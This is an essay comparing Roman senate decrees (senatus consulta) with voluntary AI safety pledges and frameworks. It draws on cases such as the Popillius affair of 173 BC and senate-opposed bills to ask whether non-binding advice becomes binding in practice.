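# Roman senate advice and voluntary AI safety guidance: does non-binding advice become binding in practice?

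## What Roman senate advice was, and how to compare it with AI guidance

A *senatus consultum* (plural *senatus consulta*; "consultum" for short) was a decree of the Roman senate. During the Republic, the period of elected government that began in 509 BC by Roman tradition and gave way to the emperors in 27 BC, such a decree was the senate's formal advice to an elected official. It had no legal force, but officials almost always followed it.

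Many of the rules that now apply to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems are likewise not legally binding. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have promised governments that they will test those models for dangers. They also began publishing their own safety policies before any law required them to. Governments have added requests and codes that a company may lawfully decline. The question is whether the Roman record gives any reason to expect these promises and requests to become obligatory in practice.

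The historian Bret Devereaux's *How to Roman Republic 101, Part IV* describes a senate that could not legislate, try cases, appoint officials, order armies or summon an assembly, but whose advice was "almost always followed". Politicians found it hard to pass a law without the senate's approval, and under the emperors its decrees, or consulta, acquired the force of law. Rome therefore seems to show advice becoming settled practice and then law, as an optimist about AI guidance would hope. One example can only show that this sequence is possible, though, and "almost always" is a historian's judgement from the surviving narratives, chiefly of the third and second centuries BC, rather than a count of decrees obeyed and ignored.

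### Who did what in the Republic

Elected officials called magistrates carried out public business, most of them for a single year. Two consuls headed the state and commanded its armies, praetors ranked below them and ran the courts among other duties, and the junior quaestors looked after the treasury. Citizens met in assemblies to elect the magistrates and vote on war and peace, and only the assemblies could pass laws. Ten tribunes, yearly officials of the common people (the plebs), could propose laws to an assembly and veto public acts, including senate decrees.

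The senate was an advisory body of about 300 members until the dictator Sulla doubled it around 80 BC. Nearly all senators had held office, and they sat for life unless the censors, who revised the roll every five years, removed them for serious misconduct. A consul who consulted the senate was therefore consulting the men he would spend the rest of his career among. These men had what the Romans called *auctoritas*, the standing that made Romans defer to a person or body with no legal power to command them. The orator and former consul Cicero, quoted in the political theorist Hannah Arendt's *What Is Authority?*, wrote that power lies with the people and authority with the senate.

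### One decree, from the question to the treasury

An unusually full record survives of the senate's business on 29 September 51 BC. The senate was considering when Julius Caesar should give up his command in Gaul. Caelius Rufus, a politician, copied the texts into a letter to Cicero, whom he kept informed while Cicero governed Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey.

Aulus Gellius records the rules for senate meetings in *Noctes Atticae*, a miscellany of the second century AD. He summarises the scholar Varro, who had written a handbook on the subject for the general Pompey when Pompey became consul without knowing how to run the senate. Only a dictator, consul, praetor, tribune, interrex (a caretaker between consuls) or prefect of the city could convene the senators, and they had to meet in a place that a priest had consecrated. The convener first made a sacrifice and looked for omens.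 A decree made before sunrise or after sunset was invalid, so the senate's advice, like a statute, could be invalid on procedural grounds.

Getting a meeting took months. Caelius's earlier reports, in *Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 8*, describe how the consul Marcus Marcellus kept pressing a motion about the provinces but could not get a quorum. The debate was postponed from 13 August to 1 September, and on 2 September there was still no quorum. Pompey moved that the senate should pass no decree for the present. His father-in-law, Scipio, moved that the senate should take up the Gallic provinces on 1 March of the following year, with no other question attached.

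The senators finally met on 29 September in the temple of Apollo, which stood outside the city's sacred boundary, so a man who held a military command, as Pompey did, could attend. Marcellus presided and put the question of the provinces. The presiding magistrate then asked for opinions in order of rank, starting with former consuls, then former praetors and so on down. By old custom the most senior former consul spoke first, but in Varro's day the presiding magistrate called first on whichever former consul he liked, a change Varro blamed on favouritism. Senators could speak on any subject for as long as they wished. Most junior members agreed with an earlier speaker, and some crossed the floor to sit beside him.

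When the speeches ended, the president put a motion and the senators voted by walking to one side of the room or the other. The president could not cut off debate, but he chose which motions to put, in what order and in what words, and he could decline to put any. Roman experts disagreed about whether every decree needed this kind of vote, called a division. Varro thought that general agreement and a round of opinions were separate ways to pass a decree, while the jurist Capito held that even a round of opinions had to end in a division.

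The presiding magistrate also drafted the text with a small committee of senators, since the senate had no secretaries, according to the entry *Senatus* in an old Harper's classical dictionary. Caelius's copy lists eight of these senators, including Scipio, whose motion the decree follows closely. The next year's consuls were to bring the consular provinces before the senate from 1 March, put nothing ahead of the matter and join nothing to it. They were to hold meetings on it even on days reserved for assemblies. If the business needed a vote of the people, the magistrates then in office were to take it to them. The senators thus acknowledged in their own advice that they could not make the law themselves. The text ends with a note that no one vetoed it.

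The pattern was old. *Decree of the Senate on the Bacchanalia* (Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne 1961) is a translation of a consultum of 186 BC against the cult of Bacchus, which survives on a bronze tablet found in southern Italy. The consultum opens in the same way, with the two consuls who consulted the senate, the date, the temple and the names of three drafters. After each group of clauses, a formula records that the proposal passed.

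The last step was to deposit the text in the public treasury, in the quaestors' care. The Jewish historian Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews, 14.219*, reproduces the heading of a decree "copied out of the treasury", which identifies the tablet it came from. The consuls of 44 BC had gone back to the senate for that decree because an earlier decision about the Jews had never reached the treasury. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus, 94*, passes on a tale that the senate, alarmed by an omen that a king was about to be born, decreed that nobody should rear a boy born that year. Senators with pregnant wives then kept the decree out of the treasury. The omen is surely legend, but the story makes sense only if its readers believed that an unfiled decree had no effect.

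### What a veto left behind, and what a law could undo

The senators passed three more resolutions on the same September day, and tribunes vetoed all of them. One, vetoed by four tribunes, declared that nobody with a veto ought to obstruct business of this kind and that anyone who did so was acting against the Republic. Another concerned soldiers in Caesar's army who were due for discharge. The third would have sent former praetors, chosen by lot, to govern Cilicia and eight other provinces. The senators had expected vetoes, so each text included an instruction to record it if anyone blocked it.

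Romans called such a recorded opinion a *senatus auctoritas*, using the same word as for the senate's standing. It still mattered, though much less than a consultum. In January 56 BC Cicero told another governor of a very weighty resolution that two tribunes had vetoed. Scribes had written it out anyway, and Cicero believed the governor had already received a copy. The fate of the Cilician resolution shows the limits of such an opinion. Caelius had warned in August that vetoes would leave Cicero without a successor, and when Cicero's year ended he had to leave his quaestor in charge. The usual remedy was to bring the proposal back another day. Devereaux notes that until the 130s BC custom discouraged a tribune from holding out indefinitely against the senate or the people, so a veto usually only delayed a proposal.

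When someone asked Pompey what would happen if a tribune vetoed a decision about Caesar after 1 March, he answered that it made no difference whether Caesar defied the senate or found someone to stop it from passing a decree.

Where a consultum conflicted with a law that an assembly had passed, the law prevailed. Cicero complicates this rule in *On the Laws (De Legibus), Books 1–3 (Excerpts)*, where he remarks that certain tribunes' laws fell in a moment "by one little line of the senate". But the dictionary entry lists among the senate's claimed rights the power to annul popular votes that had not followed the proper forms, especially the religious ones. On that reading, the senators were ruling that the tribunes' laws had never been valid, not repealing valid ones. Cicero was also a partisan of the senate, and in that passage he wanted an example of how flimsy human statutes are compared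 with eternal law. The rule still stands, though whoever decides whether a law is valid has a good deal of power over it.

### What "binding in practice" means

Arendt cites the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen for the best-known description of the senate's authority, as "more than advice and less than a command", advice that one could not safely ignore. "Safely" implies that ignoring it had consequences. Advice is binding in practice when no law requires anyone to follow it, but those addressed almost always do because they expect refusal to harm them. The harm may be a lost election, the hostility of colleagues or a ruined reputation. Arendt herself stressed a less calculating motive, reverence for the city's founders, which needed no coercion. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since a magistrate who slighted something that everybody revered would lose other people's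 respect.

Advice that is binding in practice resembles three other things, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

A legally binding rule gives a court or an official grounds to punish a breach or to treat an act as void. Asking what would happen in court to someone who refused to follow a rule is enough to tell whether it is legally binding.

Popular advice is advice that people follow because they already wanted to do what it recommends. Nearly everyone complies with it, as they do with advice that is binding in practice, so compliance rates alone can't distinguish the two. The consul who received a consultum had usually picked the question, framed the motion and supervised the drafting, so a high rate of compliance may partly reflect consuls who asked for what they already intended. The informative cases are those in which the official wanted something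 else and gave way, or refused and suffered for it. Similarly, a company that keeps to a policy it wrote for itself may partly be doing what it already intended.

Obedience under threat is different again, because someone with the power to do harm announces a punishment for a particular refusal. The Bacchanalia decree shows how one text can be advice to some people and a threat to others. It gave the senate's opinion to the consuls who had asked for it. But it also gave the people of the Ager Teuranus, the district where the tablet was found, ten days to dismantle their places of worship, and anyone who broke the rules faced a capital charge. Their compliance, if they did comply, is therefore little evidence of how strongly advice influences people. The boundary is unclear in practice, because a bad consequence that everyone expects becomes a threat once a powerful person states it. One rough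 test is whether people would go on complying if that person left office.

### Four kinds of AI guidance and five questions

Voluntary guidance on AI comes in four forms, which differ in how closely they resemble a consultum. In a pledge to a government, a company promises conduct such as safety testing, usually at officials' request. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, so the company writes the guidance it is meant to follow. In a government request, officials ask a company to do something it may legally refuse, such as letting them test a model before release. This is the closest to the Roman arrangement, except that the company did not ask for the advice. An official code or standard, such as the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, sets out recommended practice for a whole industry, and companies choose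 whether to sign or adopt it. Such a code may be backed by a statute, and the statute may then cause some of the compliance that observers attribute to the code.

These forms vary so much that anyone who picks only the similarities can make Rome seem to match AI guidance. Asking the same five questions of every case, Roman and modern, makes such selective comparison harder.

1. Who advises whom? A Roman magistrate took advice from a body that he belonged to and would go on belonging to. It matters whether the adviser and the addressee have any such lasting tie, and who drafts the text.
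2. How often do those addressed follow the advice? The answer needs refusals as well as successes, and some way of setting aside the occasions on which the advice matched what they meant to do.
3. What does refusal cost, and who imposes the cost? A price that nobody has ever paid may be very effective, or it may be imaginary. Only a refusal tells.
4. Can adverse advice stop a project? It is one thing to shape how an official does his job and another to make him drop a plan he cares about. In Rome the test is a proposed law that the senate opposed. In AI it is a model that a company wants to release.
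5. How does the practice end? Those addressed may drift away from it, or one of them may defy it openly and pay nothing. Legislators may also turn it into law, which is one form of what lawyers call hardening, the change of a non-binding text into expected practice or into law.

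## Why Roman magistrates followed the senate's advice

The first half of the second century BC is the best period for studying how Roman officials took advice, because the historian Livy's nearly continuous narrative of it survives. In *The History of Rome*, Livy begins his account of 173 BC with the two new consuls asking the senate about their provinces and armies. At that date a province was more a task, usually a war against a particular enemy, than a territory. The senators gave both men Liguria, the hill country around modern Genoa, and told each to raise two new legions and draw another 10,000 infantry and 600 cavalry from the Latin allies. Late the next year, when war with Macedon was close, they told the praetor Gaius Licinius to get fifty warships ready. Thirty-eight came from the dockyards at Rome and the other twelve from Sicily. Livy adds that officials carried out all the senate's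 measures energetically.

### Where officials almost always complied

Polybius, a well-connected Greek who wrote in the middle of that century, thought that a visitor who saw Rome while the consuls were away would take it for an aristocracy. The senate controlled income and spending. Except for payments to the consuls, the quaestors could not release money without its decree, and the censors needed it to grant funds for public works. It also sent out embassies, decided how to receive foreign ones, and took charge of investigating serious crimes in Italy, such as treason, conspiracy and poisoning. The historian T. Corey Brennan, in *Power and Process under the Republican "Constitution"*, finds this sketch invaluable but selective and too schematic. Devereaux notes that Polybius focused mostly on foreign policy, where the senate was strongest. At home it eventually had to give way to proposals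 with wide popular support.

As with foreign policy, the senate advised on the assignment of commands. The legal basis for this is unclear, Devereaux writes, but magistrates always followed the advice. By the time of Scipio Aemilianus, the general who destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, Romans treated the senate's say over troops as if it were law, and a commander could get around it only by taking volunteers. The senate's role also grew through practice alone. Until at least the mid-190s BC, it asked the people to vote on extending governors' commands in Sicily, Sardinia and Spain. After that, Brennan finds, it seems to have decided by itself.

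Magistrates also reliably followed the senate's advice on religion, though Livy describes a case where compliance did not repair the damage. In 173 BC the censor Quintus Fulvius Flaccus was building a temple that he wanted to be the finest in Rome. He stripped half the marble roof from the temple of Juno Lacinia in southern Italy, where the local people did not dare to stop a censor. The senators agreed unanimously that the tiles must go back, with sacrifices to Juno. The tiles were returned even though Flaccus, as censor, had the power to expel senators. But the contractors could find nobody who knew how to refit them, so they left them on the ground in the temple precinct.

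The decree of 186 BC against the cult of Bacchus reached much further, into private worship all over Italy. According to Livy, informers brought the cult to the senate's attention after members of the elite had joined it, and the inquiry ended in more executions than imprisonments. The bronze text is a letter in which magistrates passed on the senate's opinion to Italian communities. The senate restricted the worship rather than banning it. Anyone who claimed to need a shrine had to come to Rome and see the urban praetor, and the senate would then decide, with at least 100 members present. Without that permission, no more than five people could worship together, at most two men and three women. Men could not be priests, and no group could keep a common fund or swear mutual oaths. Local officials had to announce the terms over at least three market days and post them on bronze where people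 could easily read them.

The senate had no officers of its own to enforce any of this. Once the consuls accepted the advice, they used their own lawful powers to carry it out across Italy, so what needs explaining is why the consuls obeyed. The tablet is a small piece of evidence that officials in one distant district did as they were told, although the cult survived in southern Italy.

### What kept a magistrate in line

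A consul could formally compel senators to attend, but they could not compel him to do anything. Devereaux, following the historian Andrew Lintott, notes that the verb for convening the senate, *cogere* ("to drive together"), carried a hint of force. Consuls still listened to the senate, for several independent reasons.

One reason magistrates followed the senate's advice was that their year of office soon ended and they became ordinary senators again. Devereaux argues that a politician who trampled on the senate would soon need its members' help to win further office or honours. Magistrates could see this for themselves, so nobody had to threaten them. The incentive was stronger for a quaestor of thirty than for a consul, who had little left to win. Brennan notes, for example, that when Marcus Aemilius Lepidus became consul for the second time in 175 BC, he was the first man to do so since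 Scipio Africanus in 194.

A commander also needed things that only the senate gave out. Polybius lists corn, clothing and pay for the troops, an extension of the command when the year ran out, and consent and money for a triumph, the victory procession that was the height of a Roman career. He thought ordinary citizens depended on the senate too, because a great many had a stake in public contracts, which it could ease or cancel, and senators judged most of the larger civil suits. But a general could replace some of what the senate withheld. In 172 BC it refused a triumph to Gaius Cicereius, who had fought in Corsica, so he held one without its permission on the Alban Mount, about 27 kilometres from Rome. Livy says this had become quite customary.

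Some magistrates complied because they trusted the senate's judgment, not because they feared the consequences of defying it. Almost every Roman with experience of high command sat in the senate, and under its direction Rome had won two long wars against Carthage. A consul with twelve months to run a war had good reason to trust its advice. This motive lasts only as long as the advice works. Devereaux dates the decline of trust in the senate to the later second century, when setbacks against Carthage and then against the Spanish town of Numantia led voters to insist on a general whom the senate opposed.

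Romans were also brought up to defer to age and rank, and the senate contained nearly everybody who had both. A study of ancestral custom, *Auctoritas et mos maiorum*, holds that custom obliged a man to take counsel before any important decision, and that he gained standing by conforming. It traces the senate's authority to the continued imitation of the ancestors' conduct, whereas Arendt had traced it to the founding of the city. Coudry, in *Le Sénat romain de la République*, studies the Latin and Greek words for the senate's voting and treats the *sententia*, a senator's stated opinion, as central to a senator's role. If so, a consul who ignored senators' opinions reduced the weight of those he would give as a senator for the rest of his life.

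Among these restraints, only the tribunes had legal force. They could fine a magistrate, veto him or bring a bill against him. But they were not the senate's agents. Polybius thought they had to do what the people wanted, and a single tribune could even stop the senate from meeting. Their veto also applied only in the city. Brennan finds that most magistrates showed remarkable self-restraint inside Rome until the late 50s BC. In the field they faced far fewer checks, and neither the tribunes nor the senate was present.

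### The consul who would not undo his victory

In 173 BC the consul Marcus Popillius Laenas found a large Ligurian force at Carystum, a town of the Statellates. The Ligurians stayed behind their walls until he prepared to attack, then fought for more than three hours. Livy reports that 10,000 Ligurians and more than 3,000 Romans died. The survivors surrendered unconditionally, hoping that Popillius would be no harsher than earlier generals. He took their weapons, sacked the town, and sold them and their property.

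Popillius reported this to the senate himself, by letter. The senators thought it grossly cruel. They said the Statellates were the only Ligurians who had refused to take up arms against Rome, and that nobody would dare to surrender again after such an example. They resolved that Popillius should refund the buyers, free the captives, return their weapons and whatever property he could recover, and stay in his province until they were home.

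Popillius sent his legions into winter quarters at Pisa and went to Rome. He summoned the senate to the temple of Bellona, outside the city boundary, where he denounced Atilius for persuading it to pass the motion and fined him. He then asked the senators to rescind the decree and vote a thanksgiving for his victory. His request suggests that he took the decree seriously, since he could otherwise have ignored it and stayed with his army. Several senators rebuked him to his face, and he returned to Liguria with neither request granted and the captives still enslaved.

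The next year, 172 BC, his brother Gaius was consul. Gaius's colleague, Publius Aelius, raised the matter in the senate but dropped it when Gaius announced that he would oppose any decree. According to Brennan, consuls almost never used their powers against each other inside the city, and the outstanding exception was a veto in 95 BC.

The senators then used their control over provinces and troops. Both consuls wanted Macedonia, where a major war was about to begin. The senate assigned them both Liguria and refused to consider Macedonia until somebody dealt with Marcus. It denied them new armies and reinforcements, and also denied reinforcements to the two praetors bound for Spain, who had done nothing wrong. The consuls replied that they would do no public business beyond running their provinces, but they did not leave for Liguria. The senators were determined to pass no decrees until the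 matter was settled.

The pressure hurt Gaius and Aelius, who lost the command they wanted, but it did not stop Marcus, who kept his army and attacked the Statellates again. He wrote that he had killed 6,000 of them, and this second attack drove the rest of the Ligurians to war.

Two tribunes, Marcus Marcius Sermo and Quintus Marcius Scylla, ended the deadlock. They threatened to fine the consuls if they did not go to their province. They also read the senate a bill. If any of the Statellates who had surrendered were not free by 1 August, the senators were to swear an oath and appoint a magistrate to find and punish those responsible. The senate approved the bill and the plebs passed it. The consuls left for Liguria and took over the army only after the bill had passed. Marcus Popillius, afraid of a trial, stayed away from Rome until the tribunes threatened another bill, under which the praetor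 Gaius Licinius would judge him in his absence if he had not entered the city by 13 November.

That brought him back, and the senate got much of what it had asked for the year before. It instructed two praetors to free all the Ligurians who had not fought Rome since 179 BC, and the consul Gaius to give them land beyond the river Po. Livy says that many thousands were freed. However, they did not get their homes back, although the first decree had required this. Gaius does not seem to have hurried, since senators interrupted his report at the end of the year to ask why he had not freed the Ligurians.

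Marcus himself escaped judgment. He appeared before Licinius twice. On the third day the praetor, out of regard for Gaius and moved by the family's pleas, adjourned the case to 15 March, when his own term would be over and he could no longer give judgment. Drogula (2011), in *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors*, calls this the collusion of a friendly praetor. Like any magistrate who hesitated to offend the senate, Licinius would soon be a private senator again, sitting alongside the Popillii. The ties that usually led officials to follow their colleagues' advice led him to protect a colleague instead. Drogula mentions another praetor who, in about 170 BC, cut short a series of extortion cases by leaving for his province.

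Neither man's disgrace lasted long. *The Third Macedonian War* (Corvinus, 2018) recounts that in 171 BC Marcus pleaded before the tribunes for 23 former senior centurions who felt slighted by their new postings. Livy records him serving as an officer in Macedonia two years later. Gaius, who had blocked the senate's decree, did even better, becoming the senate's envoy to King Antiochus of Syria. Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* describes how Gaius met Antiochus, who was marching on Alexandria, and drew a circle round him in the sand.

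Advice backed only by colleagues got the senators a furious hearing and nothing more. Withholding commands and troops hurt Gaius and Aelius, but neither gave way. Only a law and the threat of fines moved anybody, and even the law did not reach the man it was aimed at. Still, the tribunes took up a grievance that the senate had already defined, and the bill let the senate choose who should investigate. Without the earlier decree, the tribunes might have had nothing to enforce.

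### How unusual was Popillius?

The senate had handled a similar complaint with less trouble in 187 BC. The praetor Marcus Furius, looking for a pretext for war, had disarmed the Cenomani, a Gallic people who had done no harm. According to Livy, the senators referred the Cenomani's complaint to the consul Aemilius, who heard it despite strong resistance from Furius. The Cenomani won, and Furius had to return the weapons and leave the province. The senate could work through Aemilius because a consul outranked a praetor, but it had no such superior to use against Marcus Popillius, who was a consul himself.

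Generals had ignored the senate before. Drogula cites a tradition that the consuls of 223 BC guessed a dispatch contained an order to lay down their commands, and left it unopened until after their battle. In Drogula's view, Romans tolerated this because they wanted victories and letters travelled slowly. In the second century BC, however, conquered enemies became subjects and allies, whose treatment mattered to Rome.

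The senate tightened its hold soon after the Popillius affair. In 171 BC the consul Gaius Cassius Longinus marched out of Italy towards Macedonia, where his colleague had been given command of the war. The senate sent three envoys after him, and Brennan thinks their message frightened him. He stayed in the east as a junior officer until at least 168, surely to avoid trouble at home. The other consul of that year, Publius Licinius Crassus, sold captives from several Greek towns, and *Livy, Periochae 41-45*, a set of ancient summaries, records that a senate decree later freed them. A praetor who had mistreated two surrendered towns in Boeotia was convicted and went into exile.

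Brennan calls the decree against that praetor an apparently unprecedented intrusion on a commander's powers within his province. Livy's accounts of 187 and 173 BC make that claim hard to accept without qualification. The conviction seems to have had less precedent than the decree, since courts had rarely punished a commander for anything except a serious loss of troops.

Over the following century the Romans stopped relying on restraint and wrote rules. They set up a permanent court for extortion in 149 BC. In about 100 BC the Porcian law forbade a governor to lead troops outside his province without a senate decree, except in transit or for reasons of state. Lintott, whom Drogula quotes, wrote that it "created a new range of offences". The dictator Sulla and then Julius Caesar added longer statutes. Connections had saved Popillius, and Brennan's overall impression is that a well-connected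 governor in the late Republic was still very hard to call to account, despite these laws.

Legal historians have long argued about the formal value of a consultum. *Senato, magistrati e popolo* (Buongiorno 2022) proposes to get past the dispute through the notion of effectiveness, which shifts the focus to what officials did. Most of what we know about that for this period comes from Livy.

Livy can make refusals of the senate's advice seem more or less common than they were. Quarrels make good stories, while a consul who does as the senate suggests gets only a brief mention, so refusals may be overrepresented in the narrative. But quiet evasion leaves even less trace than obedience. Livy also wrote long after the events, using chronicles that disagreed even about which member of the royal house of Pergamum came to Rome in 172 BC to denounce the king of Macedon. His sympathies in the Ligurian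 affair are plain. He reports the senators' claim that the Statellates had never taken up arms against Rome shortly after describing a force at their town that killed more than 3,000 Romans. Popillius presumably had a reply to the senators' claim, but Livy gives only his abuse of the praetor. Leading families were at odds throughout these years, and some senators may have cared more about hurting the Popillii than about helping the Ligurians.

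Some abuses may also never have reached the senate. It learned that Popillius had enslaved the Statellates because he reported it himself, expecting a thanksgiving. A commander who foresaw the senate's reaction could have left the enslavement out of his dispatch. Unless the victims then went to Rome themselves, as the Cenomani did, there would have been no decree to refuse and nothing for Livy to record.

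## Did the senate's opposition kill proposed laws?

A common claim about the Republic is that a proposed law needed the senate's opinion first and usually failed if that opinion was hostile. This is hard to test because politicians who gave up bills because senators disliked them left little trace of it.

Devereaux makes the cautious claim that laws the senate opposed were hard to pass. He argues that proposers needed to stay on good terms with senators, and he thinks voters took the senate's opinion seriously enough to vote down most motions it strongly opposed. If he is right about the voters, the sources should contain some cases where the senate gave a hostile opinion and the proposal was then voted down.

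A magistrate or tribune announced a bill, speakers argued about it at public meetings, and the citizens then voted in groups. Each group had one vote, and voting stopped when one side had a majority. Any tribune could veto the bill before voting began. Laws had once needed the senators' formal approval, which from 339 BC they had to give before the vote, but tribunes' bills no longer needed it after about 287 BC. By the time of the eight proposals below, consulting the senate was a custom, not a legal duty.

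| Year (BC) | Proposer and bill | Senate's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | Gaius Flaminius, tribune: public land for individual settlers | Opposed | Passed |
| 218 | Quintus Claudius, tribune: limit on senators' ships | Opposed | Passed |
| 200 | Publius Sulpicius Galba, consul: war on Macedon | In favour | Lost, then passed |
| 188 | Gaius Valerius Tappo, tribune: votes for three towns | No opinion given | Passed after four tribunes dropped a veto |
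| 167 | Marcus Juventius Thalna, praetor: war on Rhodes | No opinion given | Two tribunes vetoed it |
| About 140 | Gaius Laelius: land reform | Influential men opposed; no known decree | Laelius gave it up |
| 133 | Tiberius Gracchus, tribune: land reform | Mostly hostile; no known decree | Passed after voters removed a tribune |
| 59 | Julius Caesar, consul: land reform | Obstructed; no decree | Passed amid violence |

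### Flaminius and the senators' ships

Flaminius wanted to divide public land on the Adriatic side of Italy among individual citizens. The books in which Livy covered these years are lost, so the evidence is mostly anecdote. Valerius Maximus, a collector of moral examples, told how Flaminius would not give way until his father removed him from the speakers' platform. According to the encyclopedia article *Gaius Flaminius (consul 223 BC)*, the father faced a charge of diminishing the majesty of the Roman people and answered that he had acted as a father towards a son, not as a citizen against a tribune. The bill became law anyway. Cicero wrote that the general Fabius Maximus took the senate's side, but the historian Filippo Càssola argued that Cicero invented this to suit the politics of his own day.

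Flaminius faced retaliation for his defiance. *Lex Claudia de nave senatorum*, a law journal article, traces a feud that began when he was tribune and lasted through his first consulship, in 223 BC. His opponents tried to remove him as consul and later denied him a triumph. He was one of the two consuls in Drogula's story of the unopened dispatch.

Five years later he backed the tribune Claudius, whose bill barred senators and their sons from owning seagoing ships that could carry more than 300 amphorae (large storage jars). Livy, quoted in Prag's *Antiquae sunt istae leges et mortuae*, says that Claudius carried the law against the senate's opposition, with Flaminius as his only supporter among the senators. The law made Flaminius hated among the nobles but popular with the plebs, who rewarded him with a second term as consul, the highest office.

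Prag finds it implausible that Flaminius stood alone, since the ancient writers on him are hostile. If other senators quietly agreed with the law, then only a majority of the senate opposed it. The senate's defeat was also not permanent. By 70 BC, Cicero, as prosecutor, expected the defence lawyer to call such laws ancient and dead. Prag lists several possible reasons why the law lost force, including a size limit that was too small for the trade of the time and the apparent lack of any penalty. Caesar's extortion law of 59 BC seems to have revived the ban without the size limit.

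### The voters refuse a war

The proposal of 200 BC tests whether voters also deferred to the senate when it wanted a measure to pass. The long war with Carthage had just ended, and envoys from Athens were asking for help against Philip of Macedon. On the senate's instructions, the consul Galba asked the assembly to declare war on Philip. Livy reports that it refused almost unanimously. People were tired of fighting, and the tribune Quintus Baebius accused the senators of starting one war after another so that ordinary people would never have peace.

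The senators denounced Baebius and urged Galba to call a second assembly and rebuke the people for their lack of spirit. Galba told the voters that Philip had already chosen war, and that they could decide only whether to fight it in Macedonia or in Italy. He said Hannibal had taken five months to get from Saguntum to Italy, but Philip would need only five days from Corinth. In the second vote, the people sided with the senate.

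Vishnia, in *The Refusal of the Centuriate Assembly to Declare War on Macedon*, calls the refusal unprecedented as far as anyone knows, and doubts that Galba's speech reversed it, since he said nothing new. She suspects the state's creditors were behind the refusal. Wealthy citizens had lent the treasury money during the war with Carthage, and the last of three repayments fell due in 200 BC. The treasury could not pay both the creditors and the army. The senate eventually let the creditors lease public land within fifty miles of Rome for a token rent. Livy places this settlement after the declaration of war, but Vishnia conjectures that the creditors had asked for the land earlier and used their votes to get it.

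Vishnia's theory is arithmetically possible. The assembly that voted on war had 193 groups, called centuries, and the rich controlled far more of them than their numbers warranted. Vishnia supposes that all 70 centuries of the wealthiest class voted no, along with 12 centuries of wealthy cavalrymen and 15 from the second class. That makes 97, a bare majority, with only the six centuries that contained the senators in favour. But no ancient writer records how any century voted, and historians disagree about whether the two votes were weeks or months apart.

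Whether a speech or a land deal changed the result, the senate's opinion had failed to carry the first vote. But a friendly consul could ask the question again, which gave the senate an advantage that a bill's opponents lacked. Devereaux says that such refusals on war and peace were extremely rare and ended in a yes vote after concessions. One concession in this case was that Galba could enlist veterans of the African campaign only if they volunteered.

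### Two bills without the senate's opinion

Smith records that in 188 BC the tribune Valerius Tappo proposed giving the vote to the people of Formiae, Fundi and Arpinum, who were already Roman citizens. Livy's account of the bill is the clearest evidence for the custom of consulting the senate first, and for the limits of that custom. Four tribunes vetoed the bill because it did not have the senate's approval, but withdrew the veto when others explained that the right to grant the vote belonged to the people, not the senate. The bill passed, and Key to Umbria, a website on the history of central Italy, lists all three towns among those that gained the vote that year.

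The praetor Juventius Thalna was less fortunate in 167 BC. The Rhodians had tried to mediate between Rome and Macedon, and many Romans saw this as disloyalty. Juventius hoped to command the fleet himself and proposed war on Rhodes without consulting the senate or the consuls. According to Livy, Romans had until then always put a question of war to the senate first, and to the people only if the senate agreed.

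Two tribunes, Marcus Antonius and Marcus Pomponius, vetoed the proposal at once. Livy blames them too, because tribunes customarily waited until citizens had spoken for and against a bill. He says that tribunes who had come to veto a measure often changed their minds after hearing its supporters, while others who had promised not to interfere vetoed it after hearing its defects. His text breaks off here, so the tribunes' reasons and anything Juventius did next are missing.

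The senate had not yet decided against war with Rhodes when the tribunes vetoed it, so the veto left the decision to the senate. The senate later heard the Rhodian envoys, who wept and offered to hand over all their city's wealth. The senators who had served in the Macedonian war were the most hostile, while Cato the Elder argued for leniency. The senate replied that Rhodes would be neither an enemy nor an ally, and ordered it to withdraw its governors from Lycia and Caria. The Rhodians were overjoyed to have escaped a war.

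The bills of 188 and 167 BC had the same procedural defect, but the first passed and the second failed. Their subjects may explain the difference, since the right to vote was clearly the people's to grant, while custom gave the senate the first say on war. But the proposers also faced different tribunes, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### Three attempts at land reform

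Rich Romans had taken over much of the public land, despite an old law that capped each person's holding. Plutarch, in *Life of Tiberius Gracchus, 1–21*, says that Laelius, a friend of Scipio Aemilianus, tried to remedy this. Historians usually date the attempt to around his consulship in 140 BC. Influential men objected, and Laelius gave up because he feared a disturbance. Romans then called him *Sapiens*, which can mean wise or prudent. Plutarch mentions no decree, vote or veto. Of the eight cases, this is the closest to the common claim, but the evidence for it is one sentence that Plutarch wrote more than two centuries later.

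Tiberius Gracchus took up land reform as tribune in 133 BC. His backers included one of the consuls, the chief priest and Appius Claudius, the senate's most senior member, so he did not face a united senate. Under his first draft, wealthy occupiers would be paid for the land they had to give up. Landowners tried to turn the people against the bill, but Plutarch says none of them could match Tiberius's speeches. They then stopped arguing and went to another tribune, Marcus Octavius, who vetoed it.

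Tiberius answered with a harsher bill that offered no compensation. He forbade all other magistrates to do public business until the vote, and put his seal on the treasury so that the quaestors could not use it. On the day of the vote, supporters of the rich stole the voting urns. Two former consuls begged Tiberius in tears to take the dispute to the senate, and he agreed. Plutarch says that the senate accomplished nothing because its wealthy members had too much influence.

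Tiberius then asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office, a step Plutarch calls illegal. When 17 of the 35 tribes (the voting groups) had voted for removal, he stopped the count and pleaded with his friend once more. Octavius wept, looked at the rich men standing together, and refused. The eighteenth tribe's vote made the majority, and the land bill passed soon afterwards.

The senators could still make the law difficult to carry out. On the motion of Scipio Nasica, who held a large amount of public land, they refused Tiberius the tent that officials usually received for such work and limited his expenses to nine obols (small silver coins) a day. When the king of Pergamum died and left his kingdom to Rome, Tiberius proposed to give the king's money to the new settlers. He also declared that the people, not the senate, would decide about the kingdom's cities. Nasica led the crowd of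 senators and their followers that killed Tiberius that year. But the senate then stopped opposing the distribution of land and proposed that the people elect his replacement on the land commission.

In 59 BC, Caesar took his land bill to the senate first. Dio, a senator of the third century AD, says in *Roman History, 38.2* that Caesar read the bill out, asked each senator by name for criticisms, and promised to change or strike out any clause that displeased anyone. According to Dio, Caesar had drafted it so that nobody could find fault with it. In Dio's account, Cato the Younger admitted that he had no objection to the bill's contents but urged the senate to make no changes to the existing order at all. Caesar was about to drag him off to prison, but several senators got up to go with him. *Bibulus and the Hieromenia of 59 BC* (Vaahtera, 2022) describes Cato's tactic as a filibuster. It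 kept the senate from voting, so the people never received a hostile opinion to which they could defer.

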